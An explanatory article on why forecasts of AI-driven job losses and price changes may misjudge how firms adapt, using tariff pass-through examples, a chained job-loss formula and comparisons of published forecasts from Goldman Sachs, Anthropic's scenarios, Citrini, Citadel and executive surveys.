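# Why forecasts of AI economic disruption may miss how firms adapt and pass on costs

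## The claim and the terms it uses

A forecast of economic disruption estimates how far a shock, meaning a sudden change from outside, will move prices, output or jobs. A shock can be a new tariff, which raises firms' costs, or a new technology, which changes what they can do. Forecasters have published many estimates for artificial intelligence, and these vary widely. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports one from Goldman Sachs. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, forecasts differ partly because it is hard to predict how well firms and workers will adapt.

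Firms' adaptation is easy to overlook, but prices rise only when sellers raise them, and jobs disappear only when employers cut them or leave them unfilled.

### The claim

The simplest forecasts multiply the size of a shock by a fixed effect. Under this method, a 25 percent tariff raises prices by 25 percent, and an occupation in which AI could do 60 percent of the tasks loses 60 percent of its workers. Few professional forecasters are that crude, but many use a similar approach. Candelon, Zuluaga Martínez and Cavin, who come from consulting and private equity, describe the usual procedure for AI in *How many jobs will AI eliminate?* (2025). The forecaster identifies the tasks the technology can automate, finds the occupations that contain those tasks, and adds up the jobs in every occupation past some threshold. The three writers object to this procedure's "complete neglect of the microeconomics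 of the firm".

They conclude that such totals are an upper limit. In its strongest form, the claim allows for errors in either direction. A forecaster who ignores how firms respond can overestimate the effect, because firms avoid part of the shock, or underestimate it, because a competitor who never paid the tariff raises prices anyway. The forecaster can also get the timing wrong. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that most economic models compare the economy before a shock with the economy after it has settled, and so have trouble with the unemployment, mismatched skills and slow-moving wages in between. Finally, the forecast can be wrong about who is harmed, for example by expecting customers or employees to bear a loss that falls on shareholders or job applicants.

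Treating an effect as fixed can be defensible. If an economist estimates the effect of tariffs on prices from past tariffs, the estimate already includes whatever firms did in response, including any steps they took to avoid the tariffs. So the claim matters only where firms will respond differently from last time, for example because they had months of warning or because the new shock is far larger than any in the data. Forecasters have less past data on AI, so they more often have to assume the effect.

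It also matters whether a forecast misjudged the size of a shock or the effect of a shock of a given size. In Axios' *Why the impact of tariffs may not be what you think* (2026), the economist Brent Neiman pointed out that if the actual shock is half as large as people expected, the price impact should be about half as large too. A forecaster who misjudged only the size of the shock needs a better measure of it more than a better theory of how firms respond.

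The criticism applies to reading job-loss figures directly from AI scores, not to the people who built the scores. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) supplied the scores that most later work uses, and they wrote that they were not predicting when anyone would adopt the technology. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) call such numbers "signals, not forecasts".

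### A lamp importer

Suppose a small firm imports desk lamps. It pays a foreign factory $100 a lamp, spends $30 per lamp on rent, wages and delivery, and sells each one for $150. The remaining $20 is its margin, or profit per lamp. The government puts a 25 percent tariff on lamps. The importer legally owes the duty, typically within ten days of the goods' arrival (Gopinath and Neiman, 2025, *The Incidence of Tariffs*). Who ends up bearing the cost is a separate question, which economists call incidence.

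Pass-through is the share of a cost change that shows up in a price, so the term is clear only when the cost and the price are both specified. For example, if a 25 percent tariff applies to a $100 imported lamp and the factory still charges $100, the lamp costs the importer $125, and pass-through from the tariff to the import price is 100 percent. If the factory cuts its price to $96, the duty is $24, the lamp costs the importer $120, and pass-through is 80 percent.

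The shop price is a different matter. Suppose the factory does not budge:

| What the importer does | Duty | Margin | Shop price | Share of the duty in the shop price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tariff | $0 | $20 | $150 | – |
| Passes on all of it | $25 | $20 | $175 | 100% |
| Passes on some of it | $25 | $10 | $165 | 60% |
| Holds its price | $25 | –$5 | $150 | 0% |

Economists call it margin absorption when a firm accepts a smaller profit per unit instead of raising its price. Absorption has a limit, as the last row shows. The importer loses $5 on every lamp, so it cannot hold its price for long.

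If a 25 percent tariff applies to the $100 a factory charges for a product that sells for $150, an importer who passes on the full $25 raises the retail price to $175, an increase of about 17 percent. Dividing that increase by the 25 percent tariff gives a pass-through of only two-thirds, even though the importer passed on every dollar. The calculation understates pass-through because the retail price also covers rent and delivery, which are not subject to the tariff.

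### An accounting firm

For an accounting firm whose ten employees keep the books and prepare tax returns for local businesses, the shock could be a language model that can do some of their work. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed if a person with access to a language model could finish it in half the time or less, with no loss of quality.

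Say that each employee works 40 hours a week, 400 in all, and that exposed tasks fill 60 percent of those hours. A careless reader sees six jobs about to go. But halving the time on 240 hours of work frees 120 hours, which is three people's work. (Half is the minimum, and a model that does the whole task unaided frees more.)

Adoption is the actual use of AI in a firm's work. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models it as a cost comparison in which a firm gives a task to AI when the computing and the human time for review and correction together cost less than having a person do the task. Suppose an hour of staff time costs the accounting firm $40. Entering a batch of invoices takes a person an hour. With AI, it takes $2 of computing and half an hour of checking, or $22 in total, so the firm uses AI. A letter to a client in a dispute with the tax office also takes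 a person an hour, but checking and rewriting the AI's draft takes seventy minutes, so that task stays with a person. The comparison leaves out the one-off cost of fitting new software into the office, which would deter some firms that could otherwise save money by using AI.

If the accounting firm ends up using AI only for 80 hours of invoice entry, it frees 40 hours, one person's week. That is displacement: the loss of tasks or jobs to a machine, before any new work is counted. Whether a job goes with the tasks is still up to the firm. The whole chain fits on one line:

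jobs lost = staff × share of work exposed × share of that work where the firm adopts AI × time saved × share of the freed time that the firm turns into closed posts

For the accounting firm, that is 10 × 0.6 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 1, or one job. Setting the last three factors to 1 gives six jobs. Setting the last factor to zero, because the firm spends the freed week on clients it used to turn away, gives none. The new clients may come because the firm has cut its fees. Economists use the term demand response for the extra sales, and so extra work, that follow a fall in price. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* similarly criticizes job-loss forecasts that "move quickly from technical capability to labor-market outcome".

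### Four ways to adjust

Firms have four main ways to soften a shock. For the 2025 tariffs, the IMF's *Global Economic Outlook Shows Modest Change Amid Policy Shifts and Complex Forces* (2025) named exemptions, early buying and rerouting. The economist Jeffrey Frankel added profit margins in *Why didn't Trump's tariffs crash the economy in 2025?* (2025). Each has a counterpart in how employers treat staff.

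**Drawing on inventories.** The importer can buy six months' worth of lamps before the tariff takes effect, which economists call front-loading, and keep selling them at $150 until they run out. Frankel notes that retailers commonly keep the old price until the old stock is gone, though an economist might say this violates profit maximization. The accounting firm can do something similar through attrition, by leaving a job unfilled when a bookkeeper retires. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* quotes business contacts of the Federal Reserve who expected even modest use of AI to let them leave vacancies unfilled or skip a year's entry-level hiring.

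The importer **reroutes** if it switches to a factory in a country the tariff does not cover, perhaps at $110 a lamp. The accounting firm reroutes if it moves a bookkeeper from invoices to client advice, which is possible only if the job includes tasks AI does not do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* states this condition formally. Demand for a worker's labour falls as the average exposure of the worker's tasks to AI rises. For a given average, demand is higher when exposure is uneven, because the worker can shift effort to the less exposed tasks.

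**Absorbing in the margin** means accepting a lower profit. The importer does this when it charges $165 and earns $10. Mau (2026), in *Mitigating tariffs via USMCA may have limited 2025 price increases*, points out that the foreign exporter may do the same by cutting its own price to keep its American customers. If rivals use AI to undercut the accounting firm's fees, it can match them, keep all ten people and accept a lower profit. Keeping more staff than current work requires is called labour hoarding. If the firm's own costs fall, it can cut its fees or keep the saving as profit, which is called margin retention.

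**Using exemptions.** A trade agreement may let lamps from a member country in free of duty. Gopinath and Neiman note that claiming the exemption costs money in documents and record-keeping, so importers may claim it only when the tariff is high. The amount of tariff an exemption removes therefore depends partly on importers' choices. The equivalent in accounting is a rule that reserves a task for people. In the United States, for example, only a licensed accountant may sign an audit opinion, however good the software is. When Eloundou and colleagues had people and GPT-4 rate tasks for exposure to AI, both tended to have trouble rating work where regulation or custom calls for human oversight.

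### Smaller, later, or on someone else

Adjustment can do three things to a shock, and much confusion about forecasts comes from mixing them up. It can make the shock smaller, as when a lamp enters duty-free under a trade agreement and nobody pays the extra $25. It can delay the shock, as the stockpile does, since in month seven the importer is buying lamps at $125 like everyone else. The stockpile also makes the shock a little smaller, because the importer paid no duty on those lamps. Or adjustment can move the shock onto someone else. When the importer charges $165, the duty is still $25, but the customer pays $15 of it and the owner pays $10.

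Most real responses combine adapting with passing on costs. Switching to the $110 factory cuts the importer's extra cost from $25 to $10, but the old factory loses an order. Leaving a vacancy unfilled lets every current employee keep their job, but a graduate who would have applied loses that opportunity and isn't counted in layoffs.

A smaller shock and a delayed one look identical on any given day. At the end of 2025 Frankel asked whether the expected effects of the tariffs were now due in 2026, or whether economists had been wrong from the start. A price index alone is not enough to answer that question. It also matters how much of the buffer is left, such as the stock remaining in an importer's warehouse and the profit margin. Fortune (2025) quoted the IMF's warning that many of the factors behind the economy's resilience were only "temporary relief". A shock can also move from customers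 to the importer, who keeps the shop price steady by accepting less profit. Anyone who tracks only the shop price will then wrongly conclude that the shock never arrived.

### One firm and the whole economy

AI's effect on one firm can differ from its effect on the whole economy, and the two are sometimes opposite. Suppose the accounting firm adopts AI, cuts its fees and wins thirty clients from the firm across the street. It hires one person, and the firm across the street lets one go. A researcher who compares adopters with non-adopters finds a gap of two jobs in favour of AI, even though total employment in the town has not changed.

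The effect of AI on national employment also depends on the share of workers that adopting firms employ. If adopters employ one worker in twenty and shrink their workforce by a tenth, national employment falls by half a percent, which is easy to miss among the other changes that affect it. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), by three economists at Denmark's central bank, therefore first estimates how adoption changed staffing at the firms that adopted AI, and then how much of the change in wider employment adoption can explain.

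Comparing two groups also leaves out any effect they share equally. Amiti, Heise and Weinstein (2026), in *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-Through into Consumer Prices*, measure price rises relative to goods less exposed to the tariffs, holding conditions in the wider economy fixed. If a tariff also makes every household a little poorer, their estimate leaves that out. They do count domestic manufacturers who pay more for imported parts, and domestic lamp makers who raise their prices because imported lamps have become more expensive. ProMarket raises a similar problem with comparing workers in the same occupation who do and do not use AI. If software engineers become much more productive, other firms may move into the region and hire people whose jobs AI barely affects.

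Esposito and Zhang distinguish the work that existing employers cut from the work that comes with new products and new companies. They argue that payroll statistics record the lost work promptly and the new work late. For a while, the national figures can therefore make displacement look worse than it will turn out to be.

### Why tariffs make a test case

The United States raised tariffs in 2018–19, mainly on Chinese goods, and again in 2025 on nearly all its trading partners. These increases were sudden, their dates are known, and there are good records of them. Gopinath and Neiman calculate the rate importers actually paid, using monthly data on duties and import values for each exporting country and some 19,000 product codes. Forecasters had published their predictions for 2025 by April of that year, so anyone can compare them with what followed.

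AI adoption is harder to date and measure. A model has a release date, but firms take it up over months or years, and the evidence on use comes largely from surveys. For instance, the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) measures the share of workers in an occupation who use AI and the share of people doing a given task who use AI for it. Even in a good survey, AI use is partly a result of the conditions a forecaster is trying to predict, a problem that customs records mostly avoid. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) points out that whether a worker uses AI depends on the worker's own views, the firm's policies and the state of the labour market.

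The 2025 tariffs are also an imperfect experiment because they coincided with a boom in AI investment. Horwich (2026), in *Why has the U.S. economy been resilient*, lists that boom among the reasons the economy held up. National totals for that year mix the effects of the two shocks, so the prices of particular goods, and the duties on them, are safer evidence.

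## What forecasts of AI's effects on jobs and prices assume

The chain that led from ten accounting staff to one lost job has a version for a whole country:

jobs lost = employment × share of work exposed × share of that work where firms adopt AI × share of the lost work that new work does not offset

For simplicity, adoption here means that AI takes over the work completely, so the time saved on each task is not a separate factor. New work can come from extra clients, new products, or companies that do not exist yet.

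Take a country with 100 million workers. Suppose AI could do half of their work, firms use it for 40 percent of what it could do, and new work makes up for half of the loss. The country loses 100 million × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 million jobs. Changing one factor at a time gives:

| Change | Exposed | Adopted | Not offset | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10 million |
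| Lower exposure | 40% | 40% | 50% | 8 million |
| Higher exposure | 60% | 40% | 50% | 12 million |
| Low adoption | 50% | 10% | 50% | 2.5 million |
| High adoption | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20 million |
| New work replaces everything | 50% | 40% | 0% | 0 |
| No new work | 50% | 40% | 100% | 20 million |

Since the factors multiply, doubling any of them doubles the estimate. Adoption and new work matter most because people know so little about them. Researchers can test a model on a task today, but how widely firms will adopt it and how they will use the time it frees depend on decisions that firms have not made yet. If AI creates more work than it takes away, the new-work factor falls below zero and the country gains jobs. Anyone who reads an exposure score as a job-loss figure assumes that the adoption and new-work factors are both 100 percent, and gets a loss of 50 million jobs.

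### A ratio from past technologies

Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, bases its best-known estimate on the effects of earlier technologies. In October 2026, its economists estimated that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers. Joseph Briggs, one of the economists, explained on a Goldman Sachs podcast that they assume AI will raise productivity, meaning output per worker, by 15 percent once firms have fully adopted it. They then calculate displacement from the number of workers that earlier technologies displaced for each percent they added to productivity. Briggs and Sarah Dong also estimated that AI could automate 25 percent of US work hours, as Fortune (2026) reported in January, but the bank does not derive its displacement estimate from that exposure figure.

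The ratio comes from 赵's account of the October note, *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Each 1 percent productivity gain from technology was associated with 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points more job loss and about 0.2 points less hiring. Fifteen times 0.6 gives the 9 percent, and fifteen times 0.2 gives another 3 percent, which Lichtenberg reports as a separate drag on employment from slower hiring.

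The ratio has an advantage over the chain because it comes from past shocks and so already includes the ways firms softened them. Goldman's economists are in effect assuming that firms will adjust to AI about as much as they adjusted to earlier technologies. But a single ratio cannot show which adjustments softened the earlier shocks, so nobody can tell from it whether the same ones will be available this time.

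The economists checked the ratio at the industry level and got similar results. They also looked at 25 occupations that technology hit especially hard, including photo processors, proofreaders and file clerks. Employment in these occupations fell by an average of 25 percent over five years, and by nearly 60 percent for photo processors. Goldman treats these declines as an upper limit for the occupations that AI affects most.

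The ratio also seems less settled than the round number suggests. In August 2025 Briggs and Dong used the same 15 percent productivity gain and estimated displacement at 6 to 7 percent, within a range of 3 to 14 percent. The estimate rose to 9 percent because the bank revised its method, according to the Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact*. The 15 percent is also a forecast, and estimated displacement changes in proportion to it.

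Nine percent is also a gross figure, counting people who leave their current jobs even if they later find new ones, as Briggs expects nearly all of them to do. He points out that the US economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million. A 5 percent increase in job creation would add 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million in a decade, which is as many as he expects AI to displace. In the chain, Goldman's long-run value for the last factor is zero.

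This result depends heavily on how quickly firms achieve the productivity gain. The bank's economists found that each 1 percent of productivity growth from technology raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 points at the peak, and that the effect faded in about two years. Spread over ten years, a 15 percent gain would add roughly half a point to unemployment in any one year, which fits Briggs's statement that the yearly rise would stay below one point. If firms achieved the same gain in three years, that ratio would give 1.5 to 2 points a year, and the effects would overlap. The October note adds that layoffs may bunch in a recession, which would also make the yearly figure larger than if they were spread evenly.

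Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, said on the same podcast that he expects AI to cause a net loss of jobs over the next five years, but of less than 2 to 4 percent. His figure isn't directly comparable with Briggs's 9 percent, which is gross displacement over ten years.

### Three scenarios that fill in every factor

The most explicit version of the chain is *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It divides US workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) employ 62 percent of workers, and in the model AI affects only their tasks. The rest do work such as construction, cooking and driving. The paper presents three scenarios for 2030 without attaching probabilities to them.

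| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Net share of tasks people lose | 1% | 6.75% | 27% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | –0.5% | –3.9% | –21.5% |
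| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The net loss of tasks follows from the four inputs above it. In the substantial scenario, it is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.75 × (1 – 0.25), or 6.75 percent. The net loss is 27 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. Exposure accounts for a factor of 2.5 and adoption for a factor of 3. The largest factor, 3.6, comes from the combined effect of how much of AI's work needs no person and how many new tasks appear.

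The evidence for these inputs is uneven. For adoption, Korinek and colleagues start from a 2026 value of 10 percent. Census Bureau surveys found that 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, but the economists chose a lower figure because adopters use it for only a few tasks, and not every time. For new tasks, they rely on a study of US history, which found that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987 and ran at about half that rate from 1987 to 2017. The modest scenario assumes the more recent rate continues. The figures of 0.25 and 0 in the other two scenarios are not based on any historical estimate.

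The model also assumes that a firm needing fewer cognitive workers first stops replacing people who quit, and lays people off only if that is not enough. In normal times 0.63 percent of cognitive workers quit each month, or more than 7 percent a year. In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by 3.9 percent over three and a half years, so quits alone could cover the decline. Unemployment still rises, because people who quit find fewer openings. In the extreme scenario, most of the 21.5 percent fall comes after 2027, at close to 1 percent a month, which is too fast for quits to cover.

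How firms adjust pay matters as much as any of the AI inputs. Korinek and colleagues assume that cognitive wages close half the gap to their new market level each year, but they also reran the extreme scenario with other speeds, keeping the AI the same. When wages adjust at once, unemployment among cognitive workers is 2.6 percent and their pay is 42 percent lower than it would be without AI. When wages barely move, their pay is 2.8 percent higher, but 24 percent of them are unemployed. Workers are badly off in both runs, but a forecaster who looked only at unemployment would miss the harm in the first.

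Korinek and colleagues model demand more crudely. When AI makes a task cheaper but a person still does it, customers buy more of it, and they assume that this extra demand uses up half of the labour saved. The assumption comes from a parameter for how readily buyers switch between tasks as prices change, which they set at 0.5. They note that published estimates run from below one to above one. Above one, demand would grow so much that the task would need more people than before. Some of the economists who reviewed the work doubted that the occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a companion piece for general readers.

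The model assumes perfectly competitive markets, where every price equals cost, so no firm can keep a cost saving as profit. It also assumes that prices adjust freely, so a fall in spending cannot cause further job losses.

The scenarios help in checking looser claims. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reports that Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics and a co-author of the scenarios, wrote in July 2026 that he did not see a significant effect on the US labour market so far. Of the three scenarios, only the extreme one reaches Amodei's range, because it assumes that by 2030 firms use AI for 60 percent of the work it can affect and that AI creates no new tasks for people.

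### Lost wages and the price of computing

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a scenario that the investment research firm Citrini Research posted in February 2026, centres on the feedback that Anthropic's model excludes. In this hypothetical history, US unemployment reaches 10.2 percent in 2028, and every adjustment firms make enlarges the shock. Companies lay off office workers and put the savings into more AI. The people they laid off spend less or take worse-paid work, sales fall, and companies under pressure lay off more workers.

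Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, published a reply with three main arguments. Its economists first argued that new technologies spread slowly, then quickly, then level off, and that the share of people using generative AI at work every day had been stable. That share is weaker evidence than it looks because it does not measure how much work people hand over to AI. Someone who starts an AI agent each morning could delegate far more in 2026 than a year earlier.

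Citadel's most original argument is that replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing than firms use now, which would raise its price. For some tasks, AI would then cost more than a person, and firms would stop substituting. The accounting firm's AI needed $2 of computing and $20 of checking for a batch of invoices, against $40 for a person doing the whole job. Computing would have to become ten times as expensive before the firm went back to entering invoices by hand. Higher computing prices would stop substitution sooner on long tasks that AI does with little supervision, because computing makes up most of their cost. AI also replaces people most completely on those tasks, so the argument has some force against Citrini's scenario in particular.

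The third argument from Citadel's economists is that spending will hold up. If firms produce more at lower cost, they reason, then prices fall, margins widen, or both. Lower prices leave customers with more to spend, and higher profits pay for investment. They add that output cannot surge while total spending collapses, because the national accounts define the two as equal. That definition is correct but rules out less than they suggest. If laid-off workers cut their spending and nobody else spends more, firms sell less and measured output falls too, so the accounts still balance. Citadel's economists concede that owners of capital spend a smaller share of extra income than wage earners do. Their expectation that investment and government action will fill the gap is a forecast and does not follow from the accounting.

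Neither Citrini nor Citadel attached a probability to its view, and Citadel gave no unemployment figure of its own. Unlike Anthropic's model, both allow for firms keeping savings as profit. In Citrini's scenario, margins widen after the first layoffs, and companies spend the extra profit on more AI.

### Asking economists and asking firms

Other researchers ask people for their forecasts and leave each person to weigh the factors. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with a record of high accuracy, and 401 members of the public. They asked what each person expected overall, and then what each expected if AI progress by 2030 turned out slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid case, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

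The researchers told respondents that these cases described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms and trouble fitting AI into firms could delay its use. The answers therefore take adoption into account, but the size of the delay each person assumed is unknown.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress at 61 percent. Yet the median respondent in every group surveyed expected the economy to grow 2.5 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent in standard medium-run forecasts. In their written explanations, economists pointed to the decades that electricity and personal computers took to raise productivity, the time needed to build power plants and data centres, and an ageing population.

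Economists gave the rapid case a 14 percent chance. If it happened, their median forecast for 2050 was growth of 3.5 percent a year and a labour force participation rate (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) of 55 percent, down from 62.6 percent in 2025. They attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. Their 80 percent ranges for 2050 were very wide, from 1 to 7 percent for growth and from 45.5 to 61 percent for participation.

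Karger and colleagues found that long-run forecasts differed mainly because experts disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how capable it would become. This matches the arithmetic of the chain, where the later factors have the widest range. Better information about AI's abilities would therefore settle only a small part of the disagreement.

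Executives know things about their own firms that economists do not. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026, in which 69 percent of firms used AI. More than nine in ten executives said AI had not changed employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 percent said it had not changed productivity. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and to cut employment by 0.7 percent, on average. That cut would amount to about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries.

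These answers cover everything an executive thinks the firm will do, including delaying adoption and retraining staff. The researchers asked some of the British firms that expected cuts how they would make them, and the firms attributed about two-thirds of the reduction to hiring fewer people. Goldman's economists found a different pattern in their 25 occupations. More people left or lost their jobs in 19 of them, by an average of 3.8 points a year, while hiring fell in only 13, by an average of 0.7 points. Those occupations were extreme cases, but executives may also find it easier to predict a hiring freeze than a layoff.

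The executives' answers leave out jobs at companies that do not exist yet, and Yotzov and colleagues did not ask about the extra demand that would follow if AI made people richer. Both omissions make the employment forecast too gloomy for the economy as a whole. Another possible omission would make it too optimistic. An executive whose firm loses clients to a rival with better AI may blame the rival, or the economy, and report that AI had no effect.

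The averages probably hide some of the largest cuts. Executives chose from five bands, and Yotzov and colleagues counted every cut of more than 5 percent as 7.5 percent, so a firm that planned to halve its staff counted the same as one that planned to trim it by 6 percent. Only 8 percent of firms chose that band, but they account for more than half of all expected cuts. If those firms' cuts actually averaged 15 percent, the overall forecast would be a fall of 1.3 percent.

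Executives' earlier one-year forecasts of sales and employment were close to what happened, and the surveys also track national output and employment well over ten years. But while finance directors are used to forecasting next year's headcount, forecasting how much of a change over three years will be due to AI is new, and the executives used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Their views were also changing quickly. In early 2025, British firms expected AI to cut employment by 0.8 percent over three years, and by the following winter they expected 1.4 percent.

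Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to about 3,000 US employees, who expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent, whereas US executives expected it to reduce employment by 1.2 percent. Employees may not know that their firms plan to hire fewer people, since they don't see jobs that are never advertised.

US executives' job forecasts are close to what Goldman's ratio implies. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by about 2.25 percent in three years. Multiplying that by 0.5 to 0.6 gives a loss of 1.1 to 1.35 percent of jobs, and they expected a loss of 1.2 percent. The measures differ, because Goldman counts gross displacement and executives report the net change at their own firms. Still, the comparison suggests that Goldman and the executives disagree mostly about the size and timing of the productivity gain, and agree fairly well on how many jobs would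 be lost for a given gain.

The answers reporting no effect so far are now about a year old. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, December 2026) quotes Dong of Goldman as writing that AI's effect on the labour market had "become increasingly visible in recent months". Dong found it in a few industries, including marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology.

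### Prices up first, then down

Price forecasts have the same gap between what a technology makes possible and what firms do with it. AI should lower the cost of producing many things, but whether customers benefit depends on how much of the savings firms pass on through lower prices.

Goldman's economists think AI is raising prices for now. One of them, Manuel Abecasis, estimated in May 2026 that AI had added about 0.3 percentage points to US inflation over the previous year and would add as much again over the next (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman*). That estimate is for core PCE, the price index for consumer spending without food and energy that the Federal Reserve watches most closely. The effect on core CPI, another common index, was only 0.1 points.

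The pressure comes from memory chips, electricity and software. Data centres compete with phone and computer makers for chips and with households for electricity. Software price rises may have little to do with higher costs. Microsoft raised the price of a personal Office subscription by 30 percent in January 2025, and Intuit raised QuickBooks by 45 percent that August, both alongside new AI features. Goldman's economists noted that official statistics count the whole increase as inflation, without adjusting for the added features. So some of the 0.3 points comes from what sellers thought customers would pay and from how statisticians treat new features.

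Goldman expects AI to push inflation down later, once productivity gains are widespread. Past productivity booms lowered inflation in this way until higher wages offset the effect. This forecast assumes that firms pass on much of what they save. David Kelly, a strategist at J.P. Morgan Asset Management, offered a reason to think they will, which is that AI makes it easier for buyers to compare prices. He also observed that sellers were passing on only some of the higher cost of chips and absorbing the rest in their margins. Sellers could widen those margins again when costs fall, which would delay or reduce the price cuts. Goldman gives a size and a period for the initial rise in inflation but not for the later fall.

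In a 2024 model from the Bank for International Settlements (Working Paper 1179), AI's first effect on inflation depends partly on whether households and firms expect its productivity gains. The model treats AI as a lasting rise in productivity that differs between industries. If households and firms do not expect the gains, inflation falls at first because goods become cheaper to make, then rises moderately as people spend their higher incomes. If they do expect the gains, they spend and invest before the gains arrive, and inflation rises straight away. The building boom of 2025 and 2026 looks more like the second case.

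### Which adjustments each forecast covers

The table sorts the forecasts by how they handle each way firms can soften or redirect a shock. "Includes" means the forecast has a mechanism or a direct answer for it. "Crude" means the forecast relies on a single assumption, a historical average, or an allowance that nobody can inspect. The table omits the Bank for International Settlements model because the model concerns expectations more than firms' choices.

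| Forecast | Slow or partial adoption | Fewer hires before layoffs | Moving workers to other work | Extra demand | Profit margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs on jobs | Crude: full adoption over ten years | Includes: separate 3% estimate | Crude: new jobs absorb everyone | Crude: inside the historical ratio | Crude: inside the historical ratio |
| Korinek and colleagues | Includes | Includes | Includes: between two groups of jobs | Crude: one fixed value | Omits |
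| Karger and colleagues | Crude: left to each respondent | Crude: left to each respondent | Crude: left to each respondent | Crude: left to each respondent | Crude: left to each respondent |
| Citrini Research | Crude: assumes fast adoption | Omits | Crude: into worse-paid work | Crude: lost wages cut demand | Crude: savings buy more AI |
| Citadel Securities | Includes, without figures | Omits | Crude: general appeal to history | Includes, without figures | Crude: mentions wider margins |
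| Yotzov and colleagues | Includes | Includes | Crude: own firm only | Crude: own firm only | Omits |
| Goldman Sachs on prices | Crude: gives no date for the gains | Does not apply | Does not apply | Includes: AI construction boom | Crude: assumes savings reach prices |

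## Announced shock and effective shock: exemptions, lags and partial adoption

Most AI forecasts are about the future and cannot be checked yet. A full year of results is now available for the forecasts economists made for the US economy in April 2025, days after President Trump announced sweeping new tariffs, and several prominent ones were too gloomy. One large reason is that importers paid much lower tariffs than the government had announced.

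The announced shock is the size of a change as declared or as technically possible, and the effective shock is the size firms actually face. For tariffs, the announced shock is the statutory rate and the effective shock is the actual rate, which is duties collected divided by the value of imports. For AI, the announced shock is the work models could do and the effective shock is the work firms give them.

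### The 2025 tariffs

The president imposed most of the tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on national emergencies. Tariffs on particular products, such as steel and cars, came under Section 232 of a 1962 trade act, which covers imports that threaten national security. Hammond and Burkhart (2026), in *Presidential 2025 Tariff Actions*, compiled the orders for the Congressional Research Service. The main steps were:

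| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 1, 2025 | Trump orders tariffs of 25% on Canada and Mexico and 10% on China, then puts off the first two until March 4 |
| March | The Canadian and Mexican tariffs start, but within days goods that qualify under the North American trade agreement (USMCA) are exempt. China's rate rises to 20%. Steel and aluminium pay 25% |
| April 2–3 | A 10% minimum tariff on nearly all countries, with higher rates for many, such as 20% for the EU and 46% for Vietnam. Cars pay 25% |
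| April 9 | New tariffs on Chinese goods reach 145% |
| May 12 | A truce cuts the 145% to 30% |
| June–August | Steel and aluminium rise to 50%, and copper products start paying 50%. The higher country rates take effect after repeated postponements |
| November | China's rate falls by another 10 points. Coffee, beef and some other foods become exempt |
| February 20, 2026 | The Supreme Court rules that the emergency law does not authorize tariffs |
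| February 24, 2026 | A temporary 10% surcharge on imports replaces them |
| July 24, 2026 | The surcharge expires. New tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on 60 trading partners take over |

The ruling struck down the 10 percent minimum as well as the higher rates on Canada, Mexico and China, according to the American Society of International Law. The steel and car tariffs rested on a different law and stayed in place. The president had said he would raise the replacement surcharge to 15 percent, the law firm Paul, Weiss noted, but it was still 10 percent when it expired, as ABC News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026) reported. The government also had to refund the unlawful tariffs, so importers later recovered part of what they paid in 2025.

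### Forecasts from April 2025

On April 4, 2025, JPMorgan became the first major US bank to forecast a recession for that year. Its chief US economist, Michael Feroli, told clients that output would shrink by 0.3 percent between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, and that unemployment would rise over time to 5.3 percent (Fortune, 2025). The bank also expected core PCE inflation to reach 4.4 percent by year-end, according to Business Today's *First Wall Street warning* (2025).

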